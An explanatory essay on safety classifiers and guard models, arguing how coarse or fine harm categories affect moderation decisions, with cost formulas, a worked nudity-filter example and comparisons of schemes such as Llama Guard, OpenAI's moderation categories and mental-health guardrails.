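# Safety classifiers whose categories are too coarse for good decisions

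## How a set of categories limits what a safety system can do

A safety classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories so that a person or another program can act on the result. Social media companies run classifiers on posts to find those that break their rules, chatbot companies run them on questions and answers, and makers of driving systems use them to tell pedestrians from parked cars. Someone has to choose the categories before the sorting starts. If the categories are too coarse, two cases that call for different treatment get the same label, and the system has to treat one of them wrongly, however accurately it applies the labels.

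Microsoft, for example, sells developers an image filter with three labels, which it defines as adult (explicitly sexual), racy (sexually suggestive) and gory (showing blood). The filter gives each image a score between zero and one for each label, and the developer decides what happens at which score. There is no label for medical images, so a photograph that shows how to do a breast examination must count as adult, racy, gory or none of the three. A platform may well want to treat that photograph differently from both pornography and a holiday snap, for instance by leaving it up behind a warning.

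The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) tested such a photograph, released by the US National Cancer Institute, on tools from three companies. Microsoft's tool was 82% confident that the picture was "explicitly sexual in nature", Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity", and Google's gave it the highest score for raciness. These results are several years old and are weak evidence of how the same tools would score the photo today. They are still useful because a platform that removed the photo would be making a different kind of mistake depending on which result it relied on.

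### From case to label to response

A safety classifier gives each case a label, and the label triggers a response, such as removing a post, showing a warning, refusing a request, braking, or sending the case to a person. A system's category scheme is the full set of labels it can give, with their definitions. Labelling and responding are separate steps, even where engineers have linked them so closely that they look like one. For example, the moderation service of the social network Bluesky issues descriptive labels such as "nudity" and also action labels that hide a post, attach a warning or take it down. The nudity label alone covers fine art photography, life drawing, naturism and casual selfies, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026).

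Sometimes the scheme lacks a necessary distinction and puts cases that need different responses under one label. Suppose a filter has only two labels, nude and not nude, and the platform removes every image labeled nude. A nude photo from a medical examination should be allowed, but the platform will always remove it if the filter labels every image correctly. A less accurate filter would sometimes let it through. More training data can't fix this, because the filter already labels the photo correctly.

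A more familiar fault is misapplying a category: the right one exists, but the case gets another label. Microsoft's result looks like an example. A breast examination is not explicitly sexual, so under Microsoft's own definitions it should have received a low adult score, and better training could have produced one. Instagram's removal of breast cancer awareness posts that its rules allowed is another example.

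The remaining fault is the fixed response, in which an adequate label triggers a response that does not suit the case. "Explicit nudity" is a fair description of the photo. Amazon told The Guardian that its service returns labels for human moderators to evaluate further, and the photo poses no great problem for a platform that uses the service that way. A platform that deletes everything under the label can fix the resulting problem without changing the classifier.

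The cause of Google's result is harder to identify. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy), so the tool did have a label for the photo. If it scored the photo low on "medical", it misapplied the category. If it scored the photo high on both "medical" and "racy", and a platform acted only on the second score, the fault lay in the platform's response. The Guardian reported only the raciness score, so either explanation is possible. Public evidence about moderation often has this problem, because an outsider sees only that a post has gone, which any of three different faults could cause.

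### Guard models and object classes

The same faults appear in systems unrelated to nudity. A guard model checks the inputs or outputs of another AI system, or users' posts, against a safety policy. It typically reads a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer and returns a verdict, which *SalamahBench* (2026) describes as safe, controversial or unsafe, often with a harm category. The number of categories varies considerably. Google's ShieldGemma detects four kinds of risk, which *TRACE* (2026) lists as sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, while Meta's Llama Guard has fourteen categories. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most leading guard models have their categories built in during training. A company that defines harm differently risks blocking both too much and too little.

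In a driving system or a robot, the corresponding label is the object class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and so on. The class matters because the software uses it to predict how the thing will move, and the prediction feeds into the decision to brake or steer. (A pedestrian whose class kept changing figured in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona.)

Two of the faults, a missing distinction and a flag that can only block, can occur together, and fixing only the first may then make matters worse. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and found none that covers a child who mentions to a chatbot that somebody is hurting them. Child abuse appears repeatedly in these taxonomies, but as something a model must not depict or encourage, or that a user must not seek. A child's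 passing remark about a violent adult at home is therefore classified either as safe or as violent content. Every classifier in the audit also produces a flag whose only use is to block, filter or refuse. If a developer added a "disclosure of abuse" category and changed nothing else, the system would recognise the child's message and then suppress it.

Egal and Taskin also sent five invented messages of this kind to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies contained the open, non-leading question that child interviewers would ask. All six chatbots recognised the harm in one message, where the child explicitly reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. The test is small and does not establish that the gap in the taxonomies caused the weak replies. A chatbot's behaviour depends on much besides its safety labels. The audit is stronger evidence, because anyone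 can check the published definitions.

### What a coarse scheme costs

The loss from a missing distinction has an exact definition. A scheme divides all possible cases into groups, one for each label, and each group gets one response. Take a single group. Write p(x) for how often case x comes up and L(a, x) for the loss from giving response a to case x. The best the system can do is to choose the response with the lowest total loss over the group. With full knowledge of each case, it could choose the best response for each one separately. The cost of coarseness is the first loss minus the second:

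cost = min over a of [ Σ p(x) · L(a, x) ] − Σ p(x) · [ min over a of L(a, x) ]

Both sums run over the cases in the group, and for a scheme with several groups, the total is the sum of the groups' results. The result for a group is never negative, and it is zero when one response is best for every case in the group, however different those cases may look. The formula assumes that every case is in its correct group, so the result is the part of the loss that perfect labelling cannot remove.

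Splitting a group can never make a system worse if the new labels are always correct and require no extra resources, because the designer can always give both new groups the old response. Arguments for keeping a scheme small therefore have to rest on the fact that labels do require resources and are sometimes wrong.

Building categories around decisions is an old idea in AI. In *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, first presented in 1993, Horvitz and Klein (2013) observe that most methods group things by shared attributes. They propose instead to group states of the world by how similar their consequences are under each available action. For every group and every action, they take the highest and lowest utility that the action can have across the group. The gap measures how much is at stake in failing to tell the members apart. Their program, TUBA, repeatedly merges the two closest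 groups, and the designer picks a level of merging at which the gap is still tolerable. The system can then choose one action per category, using the average utility of its members or, more cautiously, the worst and best cases.

Their main illustration is an imaginary robot that collects rubbish in a university department. It can recharge, look for rubbish and record where it is, collect it, or beep for help. Its engineers want to know which of six kinds of location the robot's sensors must tell apart. At first they give rubbish collection a weight of 0.9 and quietness a weight of 0.1. Beeping for help then has a utility of 0.80 in a hallway and 0.73 in a classroom, so the program puts hallways, offices and classrooms into one group. The robot disrupts classes and meetings. After a complaint the engineers reverse the weights, and beeping now has a utility of 0.80 in a hallway and 0.17 in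 a classroom. The program now groups classrooms with offices and restrooms, and hallways with stairwells. The building and the robot's possible actions are the same as before, but the first grouping, which had been good enough, became too coarse when the engineers revised their view of what counts as harm.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives a guarantee for language-model agents that make decisions in sequence and face the same ones repeatedly, as in telecom support. Suppose that any two situations in a group differ by at most ε in the expected loss from every possible move. An agent that picks the move with the lowest average loss for the group then does at most 2ε worse per decision than an optimal agent. One ε arises because the average may understate the loss from the chosen move in the case at hand, and the other because it may overstate the loss from the best move. The paper's practical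 rule is to merge two situations when they never lead to different moves.

Some existing schemes break that rule in the opposite direction, by splitting cases that all get the same response. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025) cites an earlier scheme that divides hate speech into nine kinds by target. The division may matter to a social network, but a clinical chatbot blocks all nine kinds, so one category would be enough for its decisions.

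### A worked example

Suppose a nudity filter has flagged 1,000 images, of which 900 are sexual and 100 are medical. Leaving up a sexual image carries a penalty of 1, removing a medical image carries a penalty of 5, and correct decisions carry none. These numbers are illustrative, and the 5 is a judgement about how much worse it is to take down health information than to leave up a sexual image. The platform could also have a person review every image, which adds a penalty of 0.3 per image, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

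| Policy | Sexual images left up | Medical images removed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Leave everything up | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Human review of every image | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| New "medical" label that misreads 20% of sexual and 30% of medical images | 180 | 30 | 330 |
| The same label with both error rates halved | 90 | 15 | 165 |

With one label and a choice between removing and leaving up, the best policy is to remove every image, at a cost of 500. If each image got its own best response, the cost would be zero, so the cost of coarseness is 500. The platform should therefore pay at most 500, or 0.5 per image, for a perfect way of telling the two kinds apart. Human review is worth buying at 0.3 per image but not at 0.6.

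The example also separates two of the faults. A platform that left everything up would have a loss of 900, of which 400 comes from attaching the wrong response to the label and 500 from the missing distinction. A change of policy would remove the 400 immediately. The split between the two faults changes when the platform has more responses to choose from. If it can also send cases to a person, at a loss of 0.3 per case, the best single response to the whole group gives a loss of 300 without any new labels. So it makes little sense to call a scheme too coarse without considering which responses the system can use.

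A new label helps only as far as the classifier can apply it accurately. With error rates of 20% for sexual images and 30% for medical ones, the "medical" label lowers the cost from 500 to 330, which is still worse than sending every image to a human reviewer. Of the 250 images that get the label, 180 are sexual, because sexual images are so much more common that the 20% mislabeled outnumber the 70% of medical images labeled correctly. Leaving all 250 up is still better than removing them, since leaving up the 180 sexual images costs 180 and removing the 70 medical ones would cost 350. Sending only those 250 to a reviewer would reduce the total cost further to 225, made up of 75 for the reviews and 150 for the medical images that the classifier missed.

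With both error rates halved, using the label on its own costs 165, less than reviewing everything. Each percentage point of error on sexual images adds 9 to the total, while each point on medical images adds 5, because there are nine times as many sexual images. If the classifier still misread 30% of medical images and misread more than about 39% of sexual ones, a platform that trusted the label would do worse than one that had never introduced it.

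A distinction helps only if the classifier can apply it accurately enough, and the accuracy needed depends on how common each kind of case is and how serious each mistake is. For example, if the penalty for removing a medical image were 1 instead of 5, removing everything would carry a total penalty of only 100, and using the first version of the label would raise it to 210.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model failed to apply a new distinction. The system checks the actions of AI agents against an editable tree of policies. When researchers split an existing category for access to credentials, the model mislabelled all four test cases that the split affected. For example, it labelled a file-reading action as a benign workspace action when it belonged under the new label "password file access". The model got the other 20 cases right, so its overall score of 20 out of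 24 hid its failure on the cases the split was meant to handle. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why new categories need to be tested separately. In the example above, a "medical" label that missed every medical image would be no use, even if the classifier's average accuracy were high.

### The cases that fit nowhere

The examples so far have assumed that somebody knows which kinds of case exist, but most schemes also need a place for cases their designers did not foresee or did not think worth a label. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems in medicine, government and nursing, Bowker and Star (1999) describe such a system as a "set of boxes" into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. Ideally the boxes follow consistent principles, do not overlap, and together cover everything. Bowker and Star found no working system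 that met these requirements and doubt that any could, partly because people disagree and partly for practical reasons. For example, the first International Classification of Diseases had about 200 entries because that was the most that would fit on the census sheets of the time, and a form with 20,000 boxes would be nearly impossible to fill in.

Cases that fit none of a system's other categories go into a residual category, such as "other", "unknown", "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent. In a safety system, the residual category is often invisible because it is the absence of a flag. A filter with labels for adult, racy and gory images has a fourth group for everything else, and its response to that group is usually to do nothing.

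Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, quotes the rule in the Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations that puts an occupation in "not elsewhere classified" if too few people hold it. Under that rule, she notes, "Prime Minister" falls into this residual category, and a similar rule for diseases would put rare cases of bubonic plague in one too. She sees no simple fix. Her longest example is the early years of AIDS, when the disease was for a time called "gay-related immune deficiency". People who had caught it from blood transfusions or through work in health care did not fit the name, and their cases stayed among the unknowns for several years.

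The occupational rule is flawed because it considers only how often a case occurs. The formula for the loss from coarse categories multiplies that frequency by the loss from each wrong response. In the worked example, medical images are a tenth of the total and account for the entire loss of 500. A single image in the thousand would matter just as much if removing it caused a loss of 500. In practice, a system that files rare cases under "other" also keeps no separate count of them, so its designers may never learn that one of those cases needed its own category.

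Residual categories can also take in cases that belong in a more specific category. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database and assign each one to one of seventeen categories, three of which are residual. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that one of the three, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has its own sub-categories for nudity, adult sexual material and age-specific restrictions. These overlap with substantive categories such as the protection of minors. Anything a platform prohibits is also by definition a violation of its terms, so a platform that removes a post under its rules protecting children can truthfully report it either as an "other violation" or under the protection of minors, and the scheme has no rule for choosing between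 them.

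## The case for adding the missing categories

The most direct remedy for a missing distinction is to add it, so that each kind of case has its own label and response. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) sketches a chatbot that does this. It would pass safe answers to the user unchanged, rewrite mildly toxic ones, replace made-up ones with "I do not know the answer", and refuse in all other unsafe cases. This chatbot is a proposed extension, and the paper's own system has only the labels safe and unsafe.

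Many builders of guard models favor finer categories. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, argues that a safety policy should be fine-grained enough to identify a risk precisely. One reason to name a category is that a developer can then look for examples of it. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, so a person reading 10,000 random prompts would find about four cases. The team therefore used its current model to score a large volume of text, then labelled some texts chosen at random, some with a high score in a category, and some where the model was most unsure. This method collected up to 22 times as many examples of rare harms, but it depends on category scores, which don't exist for a kind of case that has no category.

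A developer can also measure how well a model handles a named category. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against the published rules of several platforms and reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model catches more violations and raises fewer false alarms. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A single score for all harmful content would have hidden the low result for identity misrepresentation.

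Finally, a category lets the system tell the user why it blocked a request. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) point out in *AEGIS2.0* that a chatbot usually has to give this explanation. A user who learns that the system classified a question about medication as drug dealing can dispute the label, and the developer then knows which definition or training examples to correct.

### How builders make a scheme

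New category schemes usually start from existing ones. In *Aegis*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker Nvidia compared the categories of OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective API (a classifier for toxic comments) and Llama Guard. They kept the categories that overlapped and examined the differences. They criticized Llama Guard for not separating sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, or violence from hate. They acknowledged that broader categories might be easier to predict, but said customers needed these distinctions.

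The complaint concerned the first version of Llama Guard, which had six categories according to *Defensive M2S* (2026). *Llama Guard* (2023) presented them only as a sample scheme that developers could adapt. Meta's current list of 14 categories, in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, now separates violent crimes from hate, and sexual content from child exploitation.

Builders then write a definition for each category and instructions for the people who will label examples. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made labellers rely on their own judgement, which produced inconsistent data and hurt the model's training. The team held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. They also argue that subcategories reduce disagreement between labellers, though supporters of schemes with few categories dispute this.

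For *AEGIS2.0*, 12 people labelled 34,248 prompts and conversations at least three times each, and reviewers audited 10–15% of every batch. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues audited each category separately, because overall agreement looks excellent when nearly every example is harmless. For each category, they checked ten examples that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model rated as probably harmful. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to look for likely labelling mistakes in the other half.

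When no category fitted, Nvidia's labellers chose "Other" and then either picked a harm from a list of candidates or described it in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues turned these answers into nine fine-grained categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation and unauthorised advice, to supplement the 12 core ones. In this design, "Other" is a source of new categories. It is less clear how much it uncovered, because the 2024 scheme already listed nine harms under "Other", and eight of them reappear in the later scheme with slightly different wording. Only manipulation is new, and it replaces economic harm.

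Nvidia's labellers could also mark an ambiguous case as "Needs Caution". In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of Llama Guard to treat these cases as unsafe and another to treat them as safe. The stricter version had the higher F1 on Nvidia's own test, 0.85 against 0.76, while the more permissive one did better on OpenAI's test, 0.77 against 0.68. The better treatment depends on whose rules the system enforces. If the labellers had been able to choose only safe or unsafe, they would have made that decision for every later user of the data.

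### Categories that only one platform needs

Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, uses 25 safety categories. Some are familiar, such as child exploitation, hate speech and profanity. Others exist because of what people do on Roblox, such as asking for donations, directing users off the platform, or selling random items for money. A general-purpose guard model is unlikely to have categories for these.

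To train its own guard model, Roblox gave a language model its policy document and asked for prompts that might lead a chatbot to break each rule. Three other models answered the prompts, and further models judged whether the answers broke the rules. This produced about 174,000 examples, and the company added about 210,000 from public datasets. Human testers wrote a separate set of test cases by trying to provoke violations. Three policy experts labelled each case, and a label counted only if two of them agreed.

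*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* reports an F1 of 79.6% for the finished model on this test, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for ShieldGemma and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. The finished model's lead is unsurprising because it was trained on the Roblox rules that the test covers. A more informative comparison is with a version that used the same base model and training procedure but without the examples generated from the policy, which scored 20.3%. Public data, with its more general categories, was not enough to teach the model what Roblox prohibits.

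The test set also shows that naming a category achieves little without examples. Of its 2,872 cases, 1,980 break no rule. Three of the 25 categories have no test cases, and eight more have fewer than ten. Intellectual property has one, so a model's score for catching such violations can only be 0% or 100%. Roblox cannot yet use this test to measure reliably how well a model detects violations in these 11 categories.

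### Fine categories behind a coarse verdict

Fine categories can be useful even if the finished model never reports them. Roblox describes its guard model as a binary classifier, which decides only whether something breaks the rules. Its 25 categories are useful mainly for writing the training and test data.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, takes this approach much further. Its scheme has 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generate harmful prompts and harmless counterparts that use the same vocabulary. For instance, a prompt about committing arson and one about investigating a fire might both mention an accelerant. Training on both should teach the model to recognise the intent instead of the word. The developers argue that this requires narrow categories, because nobody can write a harmless counterpart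 to "violence" in general.

The smaller of the two HaloGuard models averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public tests and beat open guard models more than 30 times its size. This result does not show how much the subcategories contributed, because the developers also used more than 1.2 million training examples, covered 46 languages and filtered their data heavily. A better test would compare the model with one trained the same way on coarser categories.

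*HaloGuard 1.0* also names three risks of a fine scheme: too few examples in each subcategory, inconsistent boundaries, and wrong labels. The developers generate a target number of examples for each subcategory and record which harmless uses a model is most likely to confuse with it. To limit wrong labels, they have another model check the data and keep the labels binary. Binary labels avoid part of the problem without solving it, because a mistake between two harmful subcategories does no damage if both count as unsafe. The mistake would still matter to a platform that wanted to respond to them differently. HaloGuard does report a broader policy category with its verdict, so a developer could block hacking requests and send doubtful medical requests to a person.

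### What the schemes separate

The number of categories is a poor guide to what a scheme can distinguish. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, has eight broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific types of risk, but one of the 27 categories is "no risk". Of HaloGuard's 46 policies, 17 describe ordinary harmless content. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) has 15 categories and 55 subcategories. It uses the subcategories to find varied images, but labels the images only with the 15 categories.

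It is useful to check which cases a scheme separates within a single subject. On self-harm, a chatbot may talk to someone who intends to hurt themselves, someone who is recovering, someone who encourages others to do it, and someone who wants instructions. The first needs help, perhaps urgently, while the second may only need the conversation to continue. The chatbot should refuse to provide encouragement or instructions, but a refusal alone would be a bad response to the first two people.

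OpenAI now divides self-harm more finely than it did in 2022, when its model predicted eight categories and self-harm was one of them. OpenAI's *Moderation* now lists 13 categories. Harassment, hate, illicit acts, sexual content and violence each have a general category and a more specific one, such as graphic violence or sexual content involving minors. Self-harm has three: a general category for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it, one for a speaker's own intent, and one for instructions.

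*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model for mental health chatbots with only three categories: safe, risk of self-harm, and risk of harm to others. The researchers chose these categories because clinicians respond to them differently. A patient at risk of self-harm needs an assessment and a safety plan, while a credible threat against someone else can create a legal duty to protect that person.

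| Scheme | Categories | Encouragement | Instructions | Speaker's own current risk | Recovery without current risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | 8 | General self-harm label | General self-harm label | No separate label | No label |
| OpenAI, current | 13 | General self-harm label, with some overlap with instructions | Own label | Own label | No label |
| Meta, Llama Guard | 14 | Same label as instructions | Same label as encouragement | No separate label | No label |
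| *SingGuard* | 27, with over 80 risk types | Own risk type | Own risk type | No separate label | No label |
| Farinhas and colleagues | 3 | No separate label | Asking about methods counts as self-harm risk | Self-harm risk | Safe |

Nvidia's and Roblox's schemes each have a single category for suicide and self-harm. SingGuard's is the most detailed in the table, with four types that include romanticising self-harm and suicide pacts, but all four describe harmful content rather than a person who needs help. Egal and Taskin found the same gap for children who disclose abuse, and adding more types of prohibited content would not fill it.

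The three-category scheme handles disclosure better because its builders asked what the system should do next. It treats past trauma as safe if nothing suggests a current risk, but counts a past suicide attempt as self-harm risk if the person links it to current suicidal thoughts. Farinhas and colleagues write that general guard models may treat a historical or third-person reference like a statement of current intent.

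Other mental health systems make similar distinctions. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) lists separate rules for direct statements, denials, quotations and figures of speech, so that "no suicidal thoughts" does not set off the same alarm as a report of suicidal thoughts. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, has a tier between "no issue" and a block for people who disclose something serious but are not in an active crisis. In this tier, the chatbot shows crisis resources and continues talking.

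The distinction between past and current risk sometimes matters less. The chatbot Ash shows a banner with crisis resources when a separate classifier confirms a suicide risk, and *Beyond Simulations* (2026) acknowledges that the banner may also appear when someone mentions suicide in the past. Since Ash can continue the conversation, an unnecessary banner probably does the user little harm. The same mistake would be more serious if the chatbot stopped responding.

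### Whether finer labels improve decisions

Most experiments measure whether a guard model labels cases correctly. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the nine fine-grained categories from their model's instructions and training, its average F1 for telling safe content from unsafe fell from 0.803 to 0.787. They attribute the difference to harms such as phishing and malware, which the core categories do not cover. The effect was small and varied between tests. The score fell from 0.847 to 0.789 on a test of whether models wrongly flag harmless wording, but rose from 0.759 to 0.789 on OpenAI's test.

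*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that sends each case to a model specialising in one area of harm. This mainly improved the choice of category, while single models were still good at separating safe cases from unsafe ones. The experiment did not test whether better labels led to better responses.

A search found no experiments that changed only how fine the labels were while keeping the model and the available responses the same. The closest is *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), which tests a safety layer for mental health conversations. The layer uses the same three categories as *MindGuard*. If it flags a message, a second model checks whether the risk is real, and the chatbot then receives a written protocol for that kind of risk.

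The researchers had a language model play patients based on accounts people had posted online. The model held 662 conversations with two chatbots, with and without the safety layer. Five psychologists, who did not know which version they were reading, judged whether the chatbot had responded properly to signs of risk. With the layer, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. The second gain is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 7 to 50 percentage points.

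This is good evidence that labels, checks and protocols together can improve what a chatbot does, at least with simulated patients. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, the company behind the layer, so a test by an outside group would be valuable. The researchers only switched the layer on or off as a whole, so the study cannot show how much the categories contributed. Perhaps a single "at risk" label with a good protocol would have done nearly as well.

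Areias and colleagues tested the second check separately on part of Nvidia's data. The check is meant to separate real risk from metaphor, exaggeration and reflection on the past. It reduced false alarms from 10% of safe messages to 1.6%, while the share of risky messages that the system missed rose from 11.2% to 12.3%. The check added a distinction without adding a category, because the messages it cleared went back to "safe".

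## The case for keeping categories few and broad

Every category in a scheme creates ongoing work. Developers need examples of it, labellers need a definition they can remember, users need to know that it exists, and anyone who later revises the scheme has another set of boundaries to check. A platform that bans all nudity will remove some medical photographs, but its reviewers can apply the ban quickly and consistently, and users can predict what will happen to their posts. A platform with ten finer rules may make worse decisions about medical photographs, even if the rules themselves suit them better, because its reviewers mix the rules up.

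The main objection is that broad categories don't spread their errors evenly. People whose cases are rare bear most of them.

### Fewer examples for each category

*Optimal categorization* (Mohlin, 2014) models a person who sorts past cases into categories and predicts that a new case will match the average of its category. A small category holds similar cases, so its true average fits each of them well, but the person has few observations from which to estimate it. A large category gives a steadier average that fits its members less well. Mohlin finds that the best categories get smaller as the person collects more data and as the kinds of case differ more from each other, and larger where outcomes are noisy or cases are rare.

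A small calculation shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a platform wants to predict how often two kinds of flagged post really break its rules. The true rates are 45% and 55%, and reviewers have checked n posts of each kind. The expected squared error of the prediction is then:

separate categories: v / n

one merged category: v / 2n + (d / 2)²

Merging two categories halves the variance of the estimated rate because the average uses twice as many posts. It also adds an error of five percentage points for both kinds of post, because the merged average sits halfway between their true rates. Separate categories do better only when n, the number of posts of each kind, is greater than 2v/d², where v is the variance of a single yes-or-no result (about 0.25) and d is the difference between the true rates (0.10). That works out to about 50 posts of each kind. If the true rates were 35% and 65%,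 six of each kind would be enough.

The argument for merging categories is strong when examples are scarce and the categories are nearly alike. It is somewhat weaker for modern guard models, because they learn from all their training examples together instead of averaging within each category, and because developers can generate more examples, as HaloGuard's developers do.

Now suppose reviewers have checked 90 posts of the 45% kind and only ten of the 55% kind. The merged average will be around 46%, which is one point off for the common kind and nine points off for the rare one. With sampling error included, the typical error is about 5 points for common posts and 10 for rare ones. A separate category would help the rare posts only after reviewers had checked more of them, because an estimate from ten posts is typically off by about 16 points.

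*A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (Fryer and Jackson, 2008) shows how the same unevenness can produce discrimination. In its example, an employer has met 100 workers, 90 white and 10 black, and half of each group are highly skilled. The employer can sort them into only three categories. The grouping that keeps the members of each category most alike puts highly skilled white workers in one, less skilled white workers in another, and all black workers in the third. The employer then expects every black worker to have middling skills, and so underrates the highly skilled ones even without any hostility towards black workers.

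This outcome depends on what the categories are for. In the same example, Fryer and Jackson calculate that sorting first by skill becomes better once judging skill correctly is worth more than 1.8 times as much as judging race correctly. An employer who cared only about skill would need just two categories and would misjudge nobody. A designer can therefore keep a scheme small without misjudging rare cases if the categories are based on the decisions they serve, as Horvitz and Klein proposed, rather than on general resemblance.

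### Several coarse questions instead of one long list

A scheme can also separate many cases while keeping each choice simple. *Coarse, efficient decision-making* (Mandler, 2018) gives the example of someone ranking films by genre (four categories), type of director (three) and fame of the actors (two). These criteria distinguish 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 kinds of film. The person has to make only ten comparisons between categories, instead of the 276 needed to compare all 24 kinds directly.

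The same approach could work for messages about self-harm. A labeller might answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Is the speaker talking about themselves?
- Is there a current risk?
- Does the message ask for or describe a method?

Three yes-or-no answers yield eight groups. Someone recalling a crisis from years ago gets yes, no, no. Someone worried about a friend gets no, yes, no, and a novelist asking how a character might do it gets no, no, yes. Each answer can also determine part of the response. If there is a current risk, the response should offer help, and if the user requests a method, the response should withhold it. With a single list of eight labels, the labeller would have to remember eight definitions and could confuse any of 28 pairs of labels.

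In *The optimality of coarse categories in decision-making and information storage*, Mandler (2016) removes one answer from a question with e possible answers and adds a new yes-or-no question. This raises the number of combinations from e to 2(e − 1) whenever e is more than 2, and repeating the step leaves only two-way questions. The paper proves that two-way questions are the only efficient choice if a question with e answers always costs more than log₂ e two-way questions, with log₂ e rounded up. For eight groups, one eight-way question must cost more than three two-way ones. The condition can fail if setting up each new question has a high cost, and the three two-way questions produce all eight groups only if every combination of answers occurs.

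In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) at Cisco ask two questions about each type of harm: whether anyone in the conversation intends it, and whether harmful material appears. When a user tries to get harassing material and the chatbot refuses, there is intent but no material. Harmful material can also appear without intent, as when a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to contain harassment. A company might want to investigate the first user but only shield the second, and a single "harassment" label would not tell them apart.

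Mandler's result is therefore an argument against long lists, but it doesn't support making few distinctions overall. Combining questions also compounds mistakes. If a labeller answers each of the three questions correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all three answers are right only 73% of the time. Rare combinations also remain a problem, because a developer may have thousands of messages about past crises and thousands about methods, but hardly any from people in recovery who mention a method.

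### Rules that give some wrong results

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers settle its content in advance, while an instruction to drive safely is a standard because somebody has to decide what it requires in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for those who judge them afterwards. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. A large platform writes a rule once and applies it millions of times, so saving even a little effort per case can outweigh a lot of drafting work.

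Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and detailed law. A tax code can contain thousands of precise rules, and a standard can fit in one line. The effort saved by settling questions in advance is therefore a reason to use fixed categories, whatever their number. Whether there should be five or fifty depends on how hard each extra one is to learn and apply.

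Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) explains why any rule gives some wrong results. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some 15-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. Following the rule means applying it even in these cases, and Schauer notes that larger categories are more likely to produce such errors. Yet he calls the usual arguments for rules, based on certainty and predictability, "frequently overstated" and puts more weight on who gets to decide. A police officer enforcing the speed limit judges how fast a car was going but does not decide which speeds are lawful.

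Schauer's point about power applies to moderation. A flat ban on nudity stops thousands of contractors, or a classifier, from deciding what counts as art. That is an advantage if their judgement is poor or varies between reviewers.

A rule that is applied consistently can still burden some people much more than others. The minimum driving age delays every careful young driver, but only until they are old enough. Schauer also mentions a restaurant that admits no dogs. If it made no exception for guide dogs, a blind customer who relied on one would be turned away on every visit, while most diners would lose nothing. A nudity ban is more like the restaurant's rule than the driving age, because it doesn't affect most users but repeatedly obstructs a breast cancer charity.

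### Do labellers agree less on finer labels?

Researchers usually measure agreement between labellers with kappa, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Bayerl and Paul, in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies of language labelling and found that the number of categories was one of seven factors that affected agreement. Those studies dealt with word meanings and speech sounds, and labellers may behave differently with harmful content.

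*Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of broad and narrow categories for harmful content. Two teams of three trained annotators labelled 428 short YouTube videos in Spanish, first as sexist or not and then by type. Agreement (kappa) on whether a video was sexist was 0.81 in one team and 0.67 in the other. For four types of sexism, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.73. Agreement was also low for some labels that a platform might use as exceptions: 0.38 and 0.39 for speech against sexism, and 0.09 and 0.34 for people reporting sexism they had experienced or seen.

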